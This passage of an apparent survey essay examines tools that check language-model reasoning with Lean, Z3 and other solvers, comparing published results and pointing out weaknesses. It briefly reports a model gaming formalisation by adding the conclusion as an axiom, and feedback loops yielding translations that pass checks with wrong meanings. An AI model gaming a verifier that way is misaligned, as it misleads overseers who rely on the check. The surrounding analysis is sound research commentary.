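Safe improves on a single attempt by 3.5 to 11.6 points, but Shepherd alone provides most of that gain. The formal score on its own is worse than Shepherd for all four models. Adding it to a reward model helps, presumably because the two make different mistakes, but combining two ordinary reward models also helps. Safe beat the best such combination by 2.3 points for DeepSeekMath and by 0.4 to 0.7 points, or roughly two to four problems in 500, for the other three models.

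Results on the other two datasets were similar. Safe's largest lead over the best single reward model was 3 points, for Llama 3 on CollegeMath. For GPT-4o on the same dataset, an ordinary reward model did slightly better than Safe.

Safe's clearer advantage is that it produces Lean proofs that anyone can rerun, while a reward model gives only a number. But the solution Safe selects may include steps without a proof, and, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the reader can't easily tell how the network arrived at its score.

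### A language model with algebra and logic tools

Zhou and Zhang (2025) avoid proof assistants in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*. For comparison, they had a language model translate whole solutions into Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and fewer than 10% of the correct solutions passed. The model had no special training for the task and had to supply every detail of the argument. Safe instead uses a specialized prover that handles one step at a time.

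MATH-VF translates the solution into SimpleMath, a formal language designed to resemble ordinary mathematical writing. Each conclusion comes with the earlier statements it depends on, rarely more than four. A language model called the critic then judges each conclusion, using SymPy for algebra and Z3 for logic. The critic can overlook small gaps that Coq would reject.

Zhou and Zhang report that MATH-VF judged 92.4% to 95.7% of solutions correctly, compared with 87.9% to 90.6% for a critic without tools. These figures are hard to interpret because the Coq method scored only 2.2% to 6.8% on the same measure. Between 10% and 21% of the solutions had wrong answers, so a checker that rejected every solution should have scored higher than the Coq method. The measure may cover only correct solutions, in which case a checker that accepted every solution would score 100%.

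ProcessBench, which has labelled errors, is a better test. MATH-VF needs no training, but its average F1 there was 74.1, compared with 78.3 for a large reward model trained to judge mathematical steps. MATH-VF scored higher only on the OlympiadBench problems, by 76.1 to 74.3.

The paper's worked example shows that a language model in charge of the tools can miss an error. The critic must check whether f(x) < 0 implies x² < y, where f(x) = 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1. It uses the factorisation (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1), but the second factor should be x² − y − 1, so f(x) < 0 implies only that x² < y + 1. Z3 correctly confirms that x² − y + 1 < 0 implies x² < y, and the critic approves the invalid step.

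But the step is false. If x and y are both 0, then f(x) is −2, which is negative, while x² and y are equal. The second factor should be x² − y − 1, with a minus sign before the 1. In the printed record, the wrong factorisation comes from the algebra tool, which MATH-VF operates through another language model. Z3 could not detect the error because it received only the faulty factor. A Lean proof of the step would also have had to prove the factorisation, which the kernel would have rejected.

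### Calling Lean during the reasoning

Safe and MATH-VF check solutions after they are finished. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lets the model call Lean while it is still solving the problem. The model reasons in ordinary language and submits important steps in English, along with their premises. A translator writes each step as a Lean theorem, and a language model translates the theorem back into English to check whether the meaning has changed. If it has, the translator tries again, up to four attempts in total.

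The prover then tries to prove both the theorem and its negation, so HERMES can report that a step is correct, that it is incorrect, or that verification failed. After a failure, the model can continue more cautiously. HERMES also stores the steps it has proved and adds the most relevant ones as premises for later theorems.

In one published example, a model was solving sin(arctan x + arccot(1/x)) = 1/3, and HERMES steered it away from assuming that arccot(1/x) equals arctan x when x is negative. The assumption is false if arccot takes values between 0 and π, and the equation then has four solutions. Under another common convention, arccot takes values between −π/2 and π/2, so the assumption is true and there are only two solutions. Lean's result therefore depends on which definition the theorem uses.

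Ospanov and colleagues also reran Safe on newer models. The table shows mean percentage accuracy over five runs on the 30 AIME 2025 problems. Skywork is a reward model that scores whole solutions.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 18.7 | 71.3 | 49.3 |
| Skywork picks from five | 30.7 | 72.0 | 60.0 |
| Safe picks from five | 22.0 | 80.0 | 46.7 |
| Safe with HERMES's translator and prover | 21.3 | 80.7 | 52.7 |
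| HERMES, one attempt | 28.0 | 84.0 | 74.7 |

The gain for DeepSeek-V3.2 is about 25 points, or between seven and eight problems. Safe raised o3-mini's accuracy by about 9 points, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse with it than on a single attempt. With the better components, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 3.4 points, or about one problem. All the models were limited to 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per problem, and DeepSeek-V3.2 ran without its long "thinking" mode. The scores therefore don't show how much Lean would add to a model with a higher token limit.

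Another experiment suggests that the proofs themselves matter, not just the instruction to stop and check. With DeepSeek-V3.1, HERMES scored 66.7% on AIME. Without the specialised prover, using only Lean's built-in automation, it scored 50.0%, close to the model's 48.0% without any tool.

HERMES used about as many reasoning tokens as a single ordinary attempt, and between a quarter and a sixth as many as the methods that choose from five solutions, roughly as expected since it writes only one. The translator and prover add computation, but Ospanov and colleagues estimate that the total was still close to that of a single attempt. With the small Qwen3-8B model, choosing from 20 or more solutions could beat HERMES, but used about 28 times as many tokens.

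In HERMES, the model decides which steps to submit, so the system doesn't produce a proof of the whole solution. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 10.4 calls per AIME problem, and the prover proved 76% of the translated steps. Human experts judged only 80% of a sample of the AIME translations faithful, even though the translations had already been compared with the English.

A faithful translation can also carry a false premise into Lean. In one of the published examples, the model uses the premise that 24ⁿ ends in 6 whenever n is even, and the Lean version states the same premise for every even natural number n. A mathematician would assume that n is positive, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, which is even, and 24⁰ is 1. The premise is therefore false, and Lean can derive any conclusion from it.

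### When the whole proof is in Lean

A model can write the entire proof in Lean instead of translating individual steps. Lean's kernel then checks every step and how the steps connect, so nobody has to trust the informal argument.

This takes far more writing, since a formal proof can't skip what everyone knows. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow considers a classic proof about randomised algorithms. Claude could formalise its hard part, a probabilistic argument, without much trouble. It was much more complicated to show that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do some simple operations on strings of bits in a reasonable time. Fortnow had thought this too obvious to mention when he wrote up the proof in 2025.

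AI systems now produce formal proofs of major results despite this burden. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and released a Lean proof with the paper. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting on-off switches to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one switch must be in its named position. According to the hypothesis, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), where n is the number of switches.

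Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm's running time is 2 to the power of roughly n log log n/√(log n), times a much less important factor. For any c > 0, that exponent is less than cn once n is large enough. The Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

People still have to check whether the Lean theorem means that the hypothesis is false, because a small slip in the statement could make the theorem worthless. The theorem has to establish that for *every* c > 0, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than 2^(cn) time. Proving this only for *some* c would be trivial, because trying every combination of true and false values is already fast enough when c is 2. The statement must also define an algorithm and its running time. If the definition failed to count some of the work, a slow algorithm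 could pass as a fast one. The kernel would accept a valid proof of either faulty statement.

Szeider published such a check in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* the day after the announcement. Szeider found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound, and did not need to judge the proof to do so. The note also shows that the paper's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the switches and rules). That is far more than any computer could store, so the theorem, though true, won't speed up any real solver.

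People also can't always learn from a Lean proof. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis, called the first version of the result that OpenAI sent completely unreadable. The outside experts prepared a clearer version before the release and planned a fully readable proof. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

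The length of a proof has little to do with how hard its statement is to check. Anthropic describes a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written by Claude, with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. This statement needs only whole numbers and powers, so almost anyone could compare the formal version with it. The statement about 3-SAT is harder to check because a reader also has to understand the definitions behind it.

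The proof assistant itself also needs some checking. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. Anthropic had two independent programs check Claude's proof.

Finally, a reader has to look for assumptions in the theorem. In May 2026, the company Logical Intelligence formalised a ChatGPT-generated paper containing a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* explains that the Lean theorem established that the counterexample follows from a deep result in number theory, which the formalisation assumed rather than proved. Developers can make such assumptions easier to find. For a release of ten mathematical results, OpenAI listed twelve main theorems, with the location and axioms of each.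 noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that someone checking the translation therefore has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

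## What is done with a failed check: abstaining, revising and retraining

Checking a finished trace doesn't by itself change the answer. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the system then withholds the answer, asks the model for a new trace, or uses the verdicts to train a model.

### Answering only when the trace passes

Suppose a system gets 1,000 puzzles like those in ProofWriter and answers only when VeriCoT accepts the trace. At the pass rate (45.2%) and precision (94.1%) that Feng and colleagues report, the outcome would be:

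| Policy | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 758 | 242 | 0 |
| Answer only if the trace passes | 425 | 27 | 548 |

Abstaining avoids 215 wrong answers but loses 333 right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer scores 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −c, answering everything scores 758 − 242c and abstaining scores 425 − 27c. Abstaining scores higher when c is above about 1.5. If c is above about 16, the accepted answers total less than 0, so the system should answer nothing.

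That leaves a wide range in which the checker is useful. By the same calculation, the range is only about 4.1 to 5.4 for the biomedical questions in BioASQ and about 3.7 to 6.7 for the tax questions in SARA, because accepted answers there are only slightly more accurate than rejected ones. Abstaining looks better if a person takes over the withheld questions, since "no answer" is then worth more than 0.

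A system can also abstain without a symbolic tool. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tests models that rate their own answers. With a permitted error rate of 10%, a small Qwen model could answer 46.3% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when answers were ranked by self-rating, and 0.9% when they were ranked by their average likelihood under the model. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, self-rating did worse than another likelihood score.

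*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares abstention with and without Lean. The system samples several solutions to a problem, groups those with the same answer, and tries to prove each answer in Lean. The most common proved answer was right 96% of the time when most of the sampled solutions had proved answers, but only 20% when few did. Another common answer may lack a proof only because the translation into Lean or the proof search failed.

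The system, called CovCal, therefore abstains unless the proved answers cover enough of the solutions and the leading proved answer is far enough ahead of any unproved one. With a translator specialised for theorem proving, it accepted about 48% of the MATH-500 problems and got 98% of those right. The most common answer was right 91% of the time. In the paper's main experiment, abstaining based on confidence alone, without Lean, kept 89% of the problems and got 97% of those right. Lean therefore added little accuracy and made the system answer far fewer questions. In a manual audit of proofs from a smaller translator, only about 43% were faithful to the problem, and some of the others proved trivialities such as X = X.

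### Asking for a new trace

VeriCoT can also send a rejected trace back to the model, along with the added premises, the formulas and the reason each step failed. The model writes a new trace, which VeriCoT then checks. The table shows percentages before and after this revision, without the optional model judge.

| Measure | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 45.2 → 60.1 | 25.3 → 33.4 | 15.2 → 25.2 |
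| Precision | 94.1 → 90.1 | 84.3 → 86.3 | 87.0 → 85.5 |
| Verified correct rate | 42.5 → 54.1 | 21.3 → 28.8 | 13.2 → 21.6 |
| Answer accuracy | 75.8 → 74.1 | 81.4 → 82.0 | 80.0 → 81.4 |

Far more traces pass, but answers hardly improve. Judging by the test set sizes, the model got about seven more questions wrong on ProofWriter, but about two more right on BioASQ and about five more right on SARA, so the gains and losses cancel out across all 1,107 questions. Including the judge's verdicts in the feedback slightly lowered accuracy on all three datasets.

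Since only rejected traces are revised, the table also shows how reliable the newly accepted ones are. For every 1,000 ProofWriter puzzles, revision adds 149 accepted traces, of which about 116 (78%) have right answers, compared with 94% of traces that passed the first time. Users can't see this difference if a system labels both kinds "verified". On SARA, about 83% of the newly accepted traces had right answers, and on BioASQ 92% did, but each figure is based on fewer than 40 traces.

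Feng and colleagues report that with revision, ungrounded steps and contradictions both became less common, while translation failures barely changed. Fewer ungrounded steps could mean that the model repaired its reasoning by correcting false claims, or that it only made the reasoning easier to verify by dropping claims that were hard to support.

Their three examples show some of each. In the mouse puzzle, the model rephrased its false claim that no other animal eats anything, which is a real repair. In the tax case, it deleted the hedged remark about jurisdiction. This did not improve the argument, and a lawyer might have wanted to know about the doubt. In the connexin example, the conflicting claims stayed in the trace. All three answers were right before revision, so revising them could not have improved accuracy.

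Results from the version of VeriCoT without premise generation are stronger evidence that revision changes how the model writes. The pass rate on ProofWriter rose from 3.3% to 30.7% after revision, while answer accuracy fell from 75.8% to 72.4%. The model probably learned from the feedback to write out premises it had left unstated, which helps a reader but doesn't make the answer more likely to be right.

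In an experiment in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), models translated mathematical statements into Lean and could try again after reading its error messages. With this feedback, the number of translations that Lean accepted as well-formed rose from 54 to 203, and the number that also kept the original meaning rose from 45 to 127. The feedback produced 82 more faithful translations, but also 67 more that passed the check with the wrong meaning. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model added the conclusion as an axiom and so got a valid but worthless proof.

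### VERGE: locating the claims to change

*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) tries to make revision more effective by telling the model which claims to change. It splits an answer into claims, then sends logical, mathematical and time-related ones to Z3 and vague or common-sense ones to a panel of model judges. If the claims cannot all be true together, VERGE looks for a *minimal correction subset*. This is a set of claims whose removal makes the rest consistent with the question, and no smaller set within it would do the same.

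One of the paper's examples is a scheduling puzzle from the US law school admission test. Six students, including George, Helen, Olivia and Robert, give reports over three days, one each morning and one each afternoon. Olivia and Robert cannot report in the afternoon. The model gives the three mornings to Robert, George and Helen. Each placement is possible on its own, but together they leave no morning for Olivia.

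VERGE sorts the claims by confidence and adds them to a list one at a time, starting with the highest. After each addition, Z3 tests whether the list still fits the puzzle, and VERGE sets aside any claim that causes a conflict. The confidence scores were 0.98 for Robert's slot, 0.95 for George's and 0.92 for Helen's, so VERGE should keep Robert and George and set Helen aside, which frees a morning for Olivia. With 20 claims, this method takes 20 calls to the solver, whereas testing every subset would take more than a million. But VERGE removes the claim with the lowest confidence, which may not be the false one.

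The suggestion in the published log for this puzzle is to move Robert instead. That alone would not work, because Olivia and Robert both need a morning and only one would be free. But the feedback was correct that Olivia had ended up in an afternoon slot, and the model then chose the only option that gives both students a morning. The explanation of the conflict seems to have helped the model despite the faulty suggestion.

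A second example shows a cleaner repair. Every guest at a party drinks wine or beer, wine drinkers eat cheese, and nobody who eats cheese likes fish. Alan is a guest who likes fish, but the model concludes that he drinks wine. Z3 finds the contradiction, VERGE prompts the model to delete the claim, and the new answer is beer. Unlike the revisions in VeriCoT's three examples, this one corrects a wrong answer.

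VERGE gives each claim a score: 1 if Z3 proves it, 0.9 if the judges support it, 0.7 if it is merely consistent with the question and 0 if it is contradictory. It accepts an answer if the claims are consistent with each other and their average score, after a penalty for unevenness, is at least 0.75. An answer whose claims are all supported by the judges scores 0.9, so it can pass without any proof. If no version passes within three rounds, VERGE returns the highest-scoring one, so it never abstains.

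The table shows percentage accuracy for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. In self-refinement, the model criticises and rewrites its own answer.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Self-refinement | VERGE without Z3 | VERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 32.0 | 42.9 | 80.8 | 84.7 |
| ProofWriter | 52.4 | 67.2 | 75.8 | 89.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | 84.0 | 72.2 | 70.2 | 91.0 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission) | 87.8 | 84.8 | 84.6 | 91.7 |
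| BBEH (mixed reasoning) | 38.4 | 37.4 | 41.7 | 58.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.2 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 30.5 |

VERGE's gains are much larger than VeriCoT's. Removing Z3 lowers average accuracy over the six benchmarks from 74.5% to 61.1%, so the solver appears to matter a good deal. On logic grids, revision without Z3 made the model worse. Over ten rounds, VERGE improved steadily on every benchmark, while self-refinement degraded in 85.2% of trials.

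More specific feedback also helped. Accuracy averaged 63.0% when the feedback indicated only that there was a contradiction, and 67.1% when it also identified the conflicting statements.

FOLIO is an exception, because nearly all the improvement there came without Z3. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B rose from 40.4% to 89.2%, even though Z3 could parse only about 30% of its formulas. The judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 70.4% on FOLIO by itself, so some of the gain may come from its help.

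### Training on checked traces

Developers can also use a checker to select training data, so that the checking is done once for a training run rather than for every question. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. They trained one version on randomly chosen traces and another on traces that had passed both VeriCoT and its model judge.

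They then added preference training. For questions where Claude's trace had passed, they sampled new traces until some failed, and trained Qwen to prefer the passing trace in each pair. The table gives answer accuracy, then pass rate, in percent.

| Training | ProofWriter | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 / 21.8 | 77.4 / 22.8 |
| Random traces | 47.3 / 24.6 | 78.5 / 22.9 |
| Verified traces | 51.1 / 23.2 | 79.7 / 22.9 |
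| Verified traces and preference training | 51.8 / 27.8 | 79.4 / 26.8 |

Verified traces beat random ones by 3.8 points on ProofWriter, or about 15 questions, and by 1.2 points on BioASQ, or about four. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of correct answers among verified traces. If so, a developer with an answer key could get much the same benefit by discarding traces with wrong answers, and the checker would be most useful where no key exists. Preference training, like revision, raised the pass rate by several points but left accuracy almost unchanged.

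Xu, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *LogicReward*, combine a proof assistant's verdicts with an answer key. They took about 6,000 questions from eight reasoning datasets and collected eight responses to each from Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o. Every step in a response gets two scores between 0 and 1:

- Premise validity measures how closely the premises that the step cites resemble sentences in the question.
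- Logic validity is 1 if the proof assistant Isabelle accepts the inference and 0 if it does not. If the translation has invalid syntax, the score is instead the average probability that the model gave to the words of the step.

The reasoning score averages these over all the steps. The LogicScore is the average of the reasoning score and the outcome score, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a response has two steps with premise validity of 0.9 each, and Isabelle accepts only one of them. The steps score 0.95 and 0.45, so the reasoning score is 0.70. The LogicScore is then 0.85 if the answer is right and 0.35 if it is wrong.

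A right answer therefore always scores at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0.5, regardless of the reasoning. Isabelle mostly affects the ranking among right answers and the ranking among wrong ones. Oddly, the fallback may give 0.9 to a step that Isabelle cannot read, while a readable step that it rejects scores 0.

Before translation, a language model adds the unstated assumptions behind each step, for example that "Dad" and "Father" mean the same. For two responses per question, it also uses Isabelle's error messages to rewrite these assumptions until the proof succeeds or it reaches a limit. This raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.60, but it carries the same risk of made-up premises as VeriCoT. The model being trained then learns to imitate the highest-scoring response to each question and to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

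On the eight datasets, training raised the mean accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.1% to 68.9% and that of Qwen3-8B from 81.2% to 86.9%. These means were calculated from the individual scores in the paper, because the averages printed beside them don't match. Xu and colleagues report that LogicReward beat a process reward model, another way of scoring the same data, by 5.4 points on Llama, but the individual scores give a lead of only about 1.5 points. When they left the answer key out of the scoring, the lead was 2 points.

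A manual check gives better evidence that the reasoning improved. The researchers examined 100 responses with correct answers, looking for invalid inferences, missing steps and unsupported assumptions. The share with sound reasoning was 11 percentage points higher for the model trained with LogicReward than for Qwen3-8B without that training. The sample is small, but because people judged it, the model could not have scored well just by learning what Isabelle accepts.

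Other researchers use the solver's verdicts to reward a model during reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the model writes its steps in a structured format that a prover can check, and earns rewards for sound steps. *Logic-Verified GRPO* uses Z3 to give a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model partial credit for each valid step. Both training variants in that experiment raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points. The main benefit of step-by-step credit was better calibration: the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely, which also helps a model decide when to abstain.

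## Translating the whole problem and letting a solver answer it

Revision and retraining both start from an argument that the model has written. In 2022 and 2023, several groups of researchers built systems without this argument, in which the model only translates the question and a program interpreter or solver works out the answer.

The first versions used ordinary code. In program-aided language models (PAL) and the similar Program of Thoughts, the model writes a Python program to solve a word problem, and an interpreter runs it. Three systems from 2023 applied this approach to logic problems. LINC translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, which has symbols for "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", and passes them to a theorem prover. SatLM has the model write the problem's constraints for a solver such as Z3. Logic-LM can use several formal languages, each with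 its own solver.

A typical system works like this:

1. The model translates the problem and the question.
2. The solver runs the translation.
3. If the solver reports a syntax error, the system sends the error message to the model, which tries again.
4. A simple program turns the solver's result into an answer, such as "true", "false" or "unknown".

Logic-LM retries in this way. LINC instead has the model translate each problem several times and takes the most common answer among the translations that run. Neither method reliably catches a translation that runs but has the wrong meaning.

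Using a solver brought large early gains over chain of thought, in which the model reasons in words without a tool. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) lists published gains of 11.6 percentage points for Logic-LM and 26 for LINC, both with GPT-4 on ProofWriter.

### One clue as a constraint

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, give a small example with three houses in a row. Each resident has a name, a lunch and a favourite colour. The translation makes every name, lunch and colour a variable whose value is a house number from 1 to 3. One clue places Peter directly to the left of the spaghetti eater. In Python, with a library for constraint problems, it becomes:

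`problem.addConstraint(lambda p, s: p == s - 1, ("Peter", "spaghetti"))`

This means Peter's house number is one less than the spaghetti eater's. The other clues become constraints in the same way: Eric eats the spaghetti and loves yellow, and the person who loves red lives next to both Eric and the pizza eater. Three more constraints ensure that no two names, lunches or colours share a house.

The code is declarative: it states what must be true but not how to find it. A person might reason that the red lover has a neighbour on each side and so lives in house 2. Eric must then be in house 3, because Peter is on his left. The translation contains none of these steps. The library searches the 216 possible arrangements and finds the only one that fits, which puts Arnold, Peter and Eric in houses 1, 2 and 3.

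The clue in the dataset actually reads "Peter is directly left of the person who loves the spaghetti eater". Taken literally, this refers to a person who loves Eric, the spaghetti eater. The translation rightly leaves out the slip, but even with an artificial puzzle, the translator may have to work out what the author meant.

### GPT-4o with and without a solver

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) separated writing a formal plan for a problem from carrying it out. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), a version of it with larger numbers, and two sets of logic questions. A model wrote the plan as code or formulas, then either worked through it in words or passed it to a Python interpreter or the solver Z3. Using the tools produced more correct answers in most settings, even though a plan that didn't run counted as wrong or as a random guess.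 Sprague and colleagues called chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation to such solvers" and recommended using a solver for symbolic problems whenever possible.

He and Wang tested GPT-4o on five datasets and found that the benefit depends heavily on the type of problem. To use the solver, the model wrote Prolog or Python and had up to ten attempts to produce code that ran. In some set-ups, the prompt included one declarative example like the puzzle above. The table shows percentage accuracy.

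| Dataset | Chain of thought | With a solver | Solver set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | 28.2 | 71.7 | Python, example |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with large numbers) | 69.1 | 78.0 | Prolog, example |
| GSM-Reversed (answer given, one input hidden) | 90.3 | 87.8 | Prolog, example |
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 87.7 | Python, no example |
| EntailmentBank (science statements) | 81.8 | 27.4 | Prolog, no example |

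The solver column mixes set-ups, which affects some of the comparisons. On GSM-Hard, the score with Python and an example was 72.6% rather than 78.0%. He and Wang ran EntailmentBank only in Prolog without an example, which was GPT-4o's worst solver set-up on every other dataset, so a better set-up might have narrowed the 54-point gap on EntailmentBank.

Most of the gain on ZebraLogic came from the example in the prompt. Without it, GPT-4o tended to write step-by-step programs that skipped parts of the reasoning, and it scored 38.1% with Python and 28.9% with Prolog, barely above chain of thought. The example, which pairs each sentence of the puzzle with its constraint, raised these scores to 71.7% and 58.8%. On the arithmetic problems, the example helped with Prolog. With Python, it raised the GSM8K score, though not to the level of chain of thought, and slightly lowered the GSM-Reversed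 and GSM-Hard scores.

Retries helped mainly with Prolog, in which GPT-4o made many more syntax errors. On GSM-Hard without an example, accuracy rose from 49% with one attempt to 71% with ten. Even after ten attempts, 80 of the 1,319 problems had no code that ran. With Python, accuracy rose only from 75% to 76%. Retries made almost no difference to GPT-4o on ZebraLogic, presumably because its mistakes there were in code that ran.

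He and Wang also tested CodeLlama-13B, a much weaker model. It solved 22.1% of GSM8K with chain of thought and 38.9% with Python. On ZebraLogic, it scored 35.2% with Python, more than GPT-4o (28.2%) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.4%) did with chain of thought. A weak model that can write the clues as code can therefore beat a stronger one that has to search for the answer itself.

The results by puzzle size show how much the search matters. "Features" are the attributes that differ between houses, such as colour.

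| Houses × features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chain of thought | GPT-4o with Python | GPT-4o with Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 × 3 | 62.5 | 87.5 | 90 |
| 4 × 4 | 10 | 75 | 72.5 |
| 5 × 5 | 0 | 42.5 | 0 |
| 6 × 6 | 0 | 12.5 | 0 |

A six-by-six puzzle has (6!)⁶, or about 10¹⁷, arrangements. A solver tries a value, backtracks when it causes a conflict, and keeps track of everything it has ruled out. He and Wang observed that the models reasoning in words tended to apply rules one after another instead of using trial and error.

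The solver's scores also fall with size, partly because larger puzzles have more clues to translate. Prolog scored at least 65% at every size with fewer than about 8 million arrangements and exactly 0% at every size with more than 190 million. None of the 25 sizes falls in between. This suggests that the search also ran out of time, even though many of the programs were correct.

On GSM-Hard, the benefit comes from exact arithmetic. In one problem, a program has 531,811 downloads in the first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. An interpreter can easily compute the total, 3,244,047.1. Some of the errors by chain of thought may just be sensible rounding, since a download count should be a whole number.

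### Knowledge that never reaches the solver

He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when a problem involves a large search but little unstated knowledge. ZebraLogic is such a case because the clues contain everything needed. GSM8K and EntailmentBank require little search, but their questions depend on word meanings and unstated facts. A model reasoning in words can use such a fact without mentioning it, but a solver can use only what the translation includes.

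Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, describe a case in which a model writes "CuteDog" in one formula and "Dog" in another. A reader would assume that a cute dog is a dog, but the prover treats the two names as unrelated, so it doesn't apply a rule about dogs to the cute dog and returns "uncertain".

Some sentences are also hard to write as facts and rules. Examples from He and Wang include statements about what is possible or necessary, and a sentence about how the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere falls when plants absorb it.

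Leaving out background knowledge can also prevent errors. In a ProofWriter puzzle that Wang and colleagues reproduce, Bob is smart, smart people are green, and the question is whether Bob is white. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned that a person usually has one main colour, so Bob is not white. But the puzzle has no such rule, so the right answer is "unknown".

### A near-tie on standard logic puzzles

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with models from 2025. They gave each method one attempt, without retries or voting, and the system guessed at random if a translation didn't run. The table shows percentage accuracy for chain of thought, then for the solver.

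| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4 / 98.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4 / 98.7 | 100 / 100 | 99.7 / 98.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.9 / 98.6 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.6 / 98.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.6 |

PrOntoQA has puzzles about invented creatures, like those of Saparov and He, and the task in LogicalDeduction is to work out the order of a few objects. Averaged over the three datasets, the solver's effect ranged from −0.25 to +0.63 points.

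The single-attempt rule removed the retries and voting that had helped Logic-LM and LINC, but it can't explain the near-tie. Chain of thought was already right at least 96% of the time, so a solver could have raised accuracy by at most four percentage points.

Some smaller models did much worse with a solver, so being good at logic puzzles is evidently not enough to make a model a good translator. GPT-5-nano fell from 98.8% to 45.0% on ProofWriter and from 99.6% to 59.0% on PrOntoQA. Random guessing gives about 33% on ProofWriter, so most of GPT-5-nano's translations probably failed to run. The smallest versions of DeepSeek-R1 kept trying to solve the puzzles in words when the prompt asked only for a translation. Qwen3-32B, however, improved on all three datasets, by 2 to 10 points.

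The solver did better on longer deductions. Wang and colleagues generated puzzles that need up to 17 steps, compared with at most five in ProofWriter and PrOntoQA.

| Steps needed | Chain of thought | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 |

Both methods did badly on the longest puzzles because they missed proofs that existed. Chain of thought was right on 29% of the puzzles whose answer was "false" and 94% of those whose answer was "undetermined", while the solver was right on 56% and 98%. One inconsistent name in the translation can keep the solver from completing a 15-step proof.

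Wang and colleagues describe the solver's lead here as an upper bound. Their program wrote each puzzle as logical formulas, which a language model then put into English, so the text may be unusually easy to translate back into formulas.

### Puzzles with implausible nouns

A solver's deductions don't depend on whether the premises sound familiar. Bansal and colleagues tested whether this makes the whole system more robust, using 81 puzzles in which earlier researchers had replaced the main nouns with implausible ones without changing the logic. They compared LINC with three ways of using the model alone, on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

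LINC's accuracy changed by less than 5 points with every model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. When the models answered without writing any reasoning, their accuracy fell by 11 to 41 points. With chain of thought, accuracy fell by 26 points for Mistral 7B and 20 for Llama 3.1 8B, but barely changed for the other three models.

However, chain of thought was more accurate than LINC with all five models, even on the altered puzzles. With Gemma 3 12B, chain of thought scored 90.1% on those puzzles and LINC scored 66.7%. LINC was steady mainly in that it made about as many errors on the altered puzzles as on the originals.

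Bansal and colleagues then had the models write a short explanation of each sentence before translating it. On 204 ordinary puzzles from FOLIO, this improved LINC by 1 to 10 points with every model, but chain of thought still did better. They also tried sending error messages back to the model. This made more translations run, but accuracy fell because more of them had the wrong meaning.

### Reasoning models and larger problems

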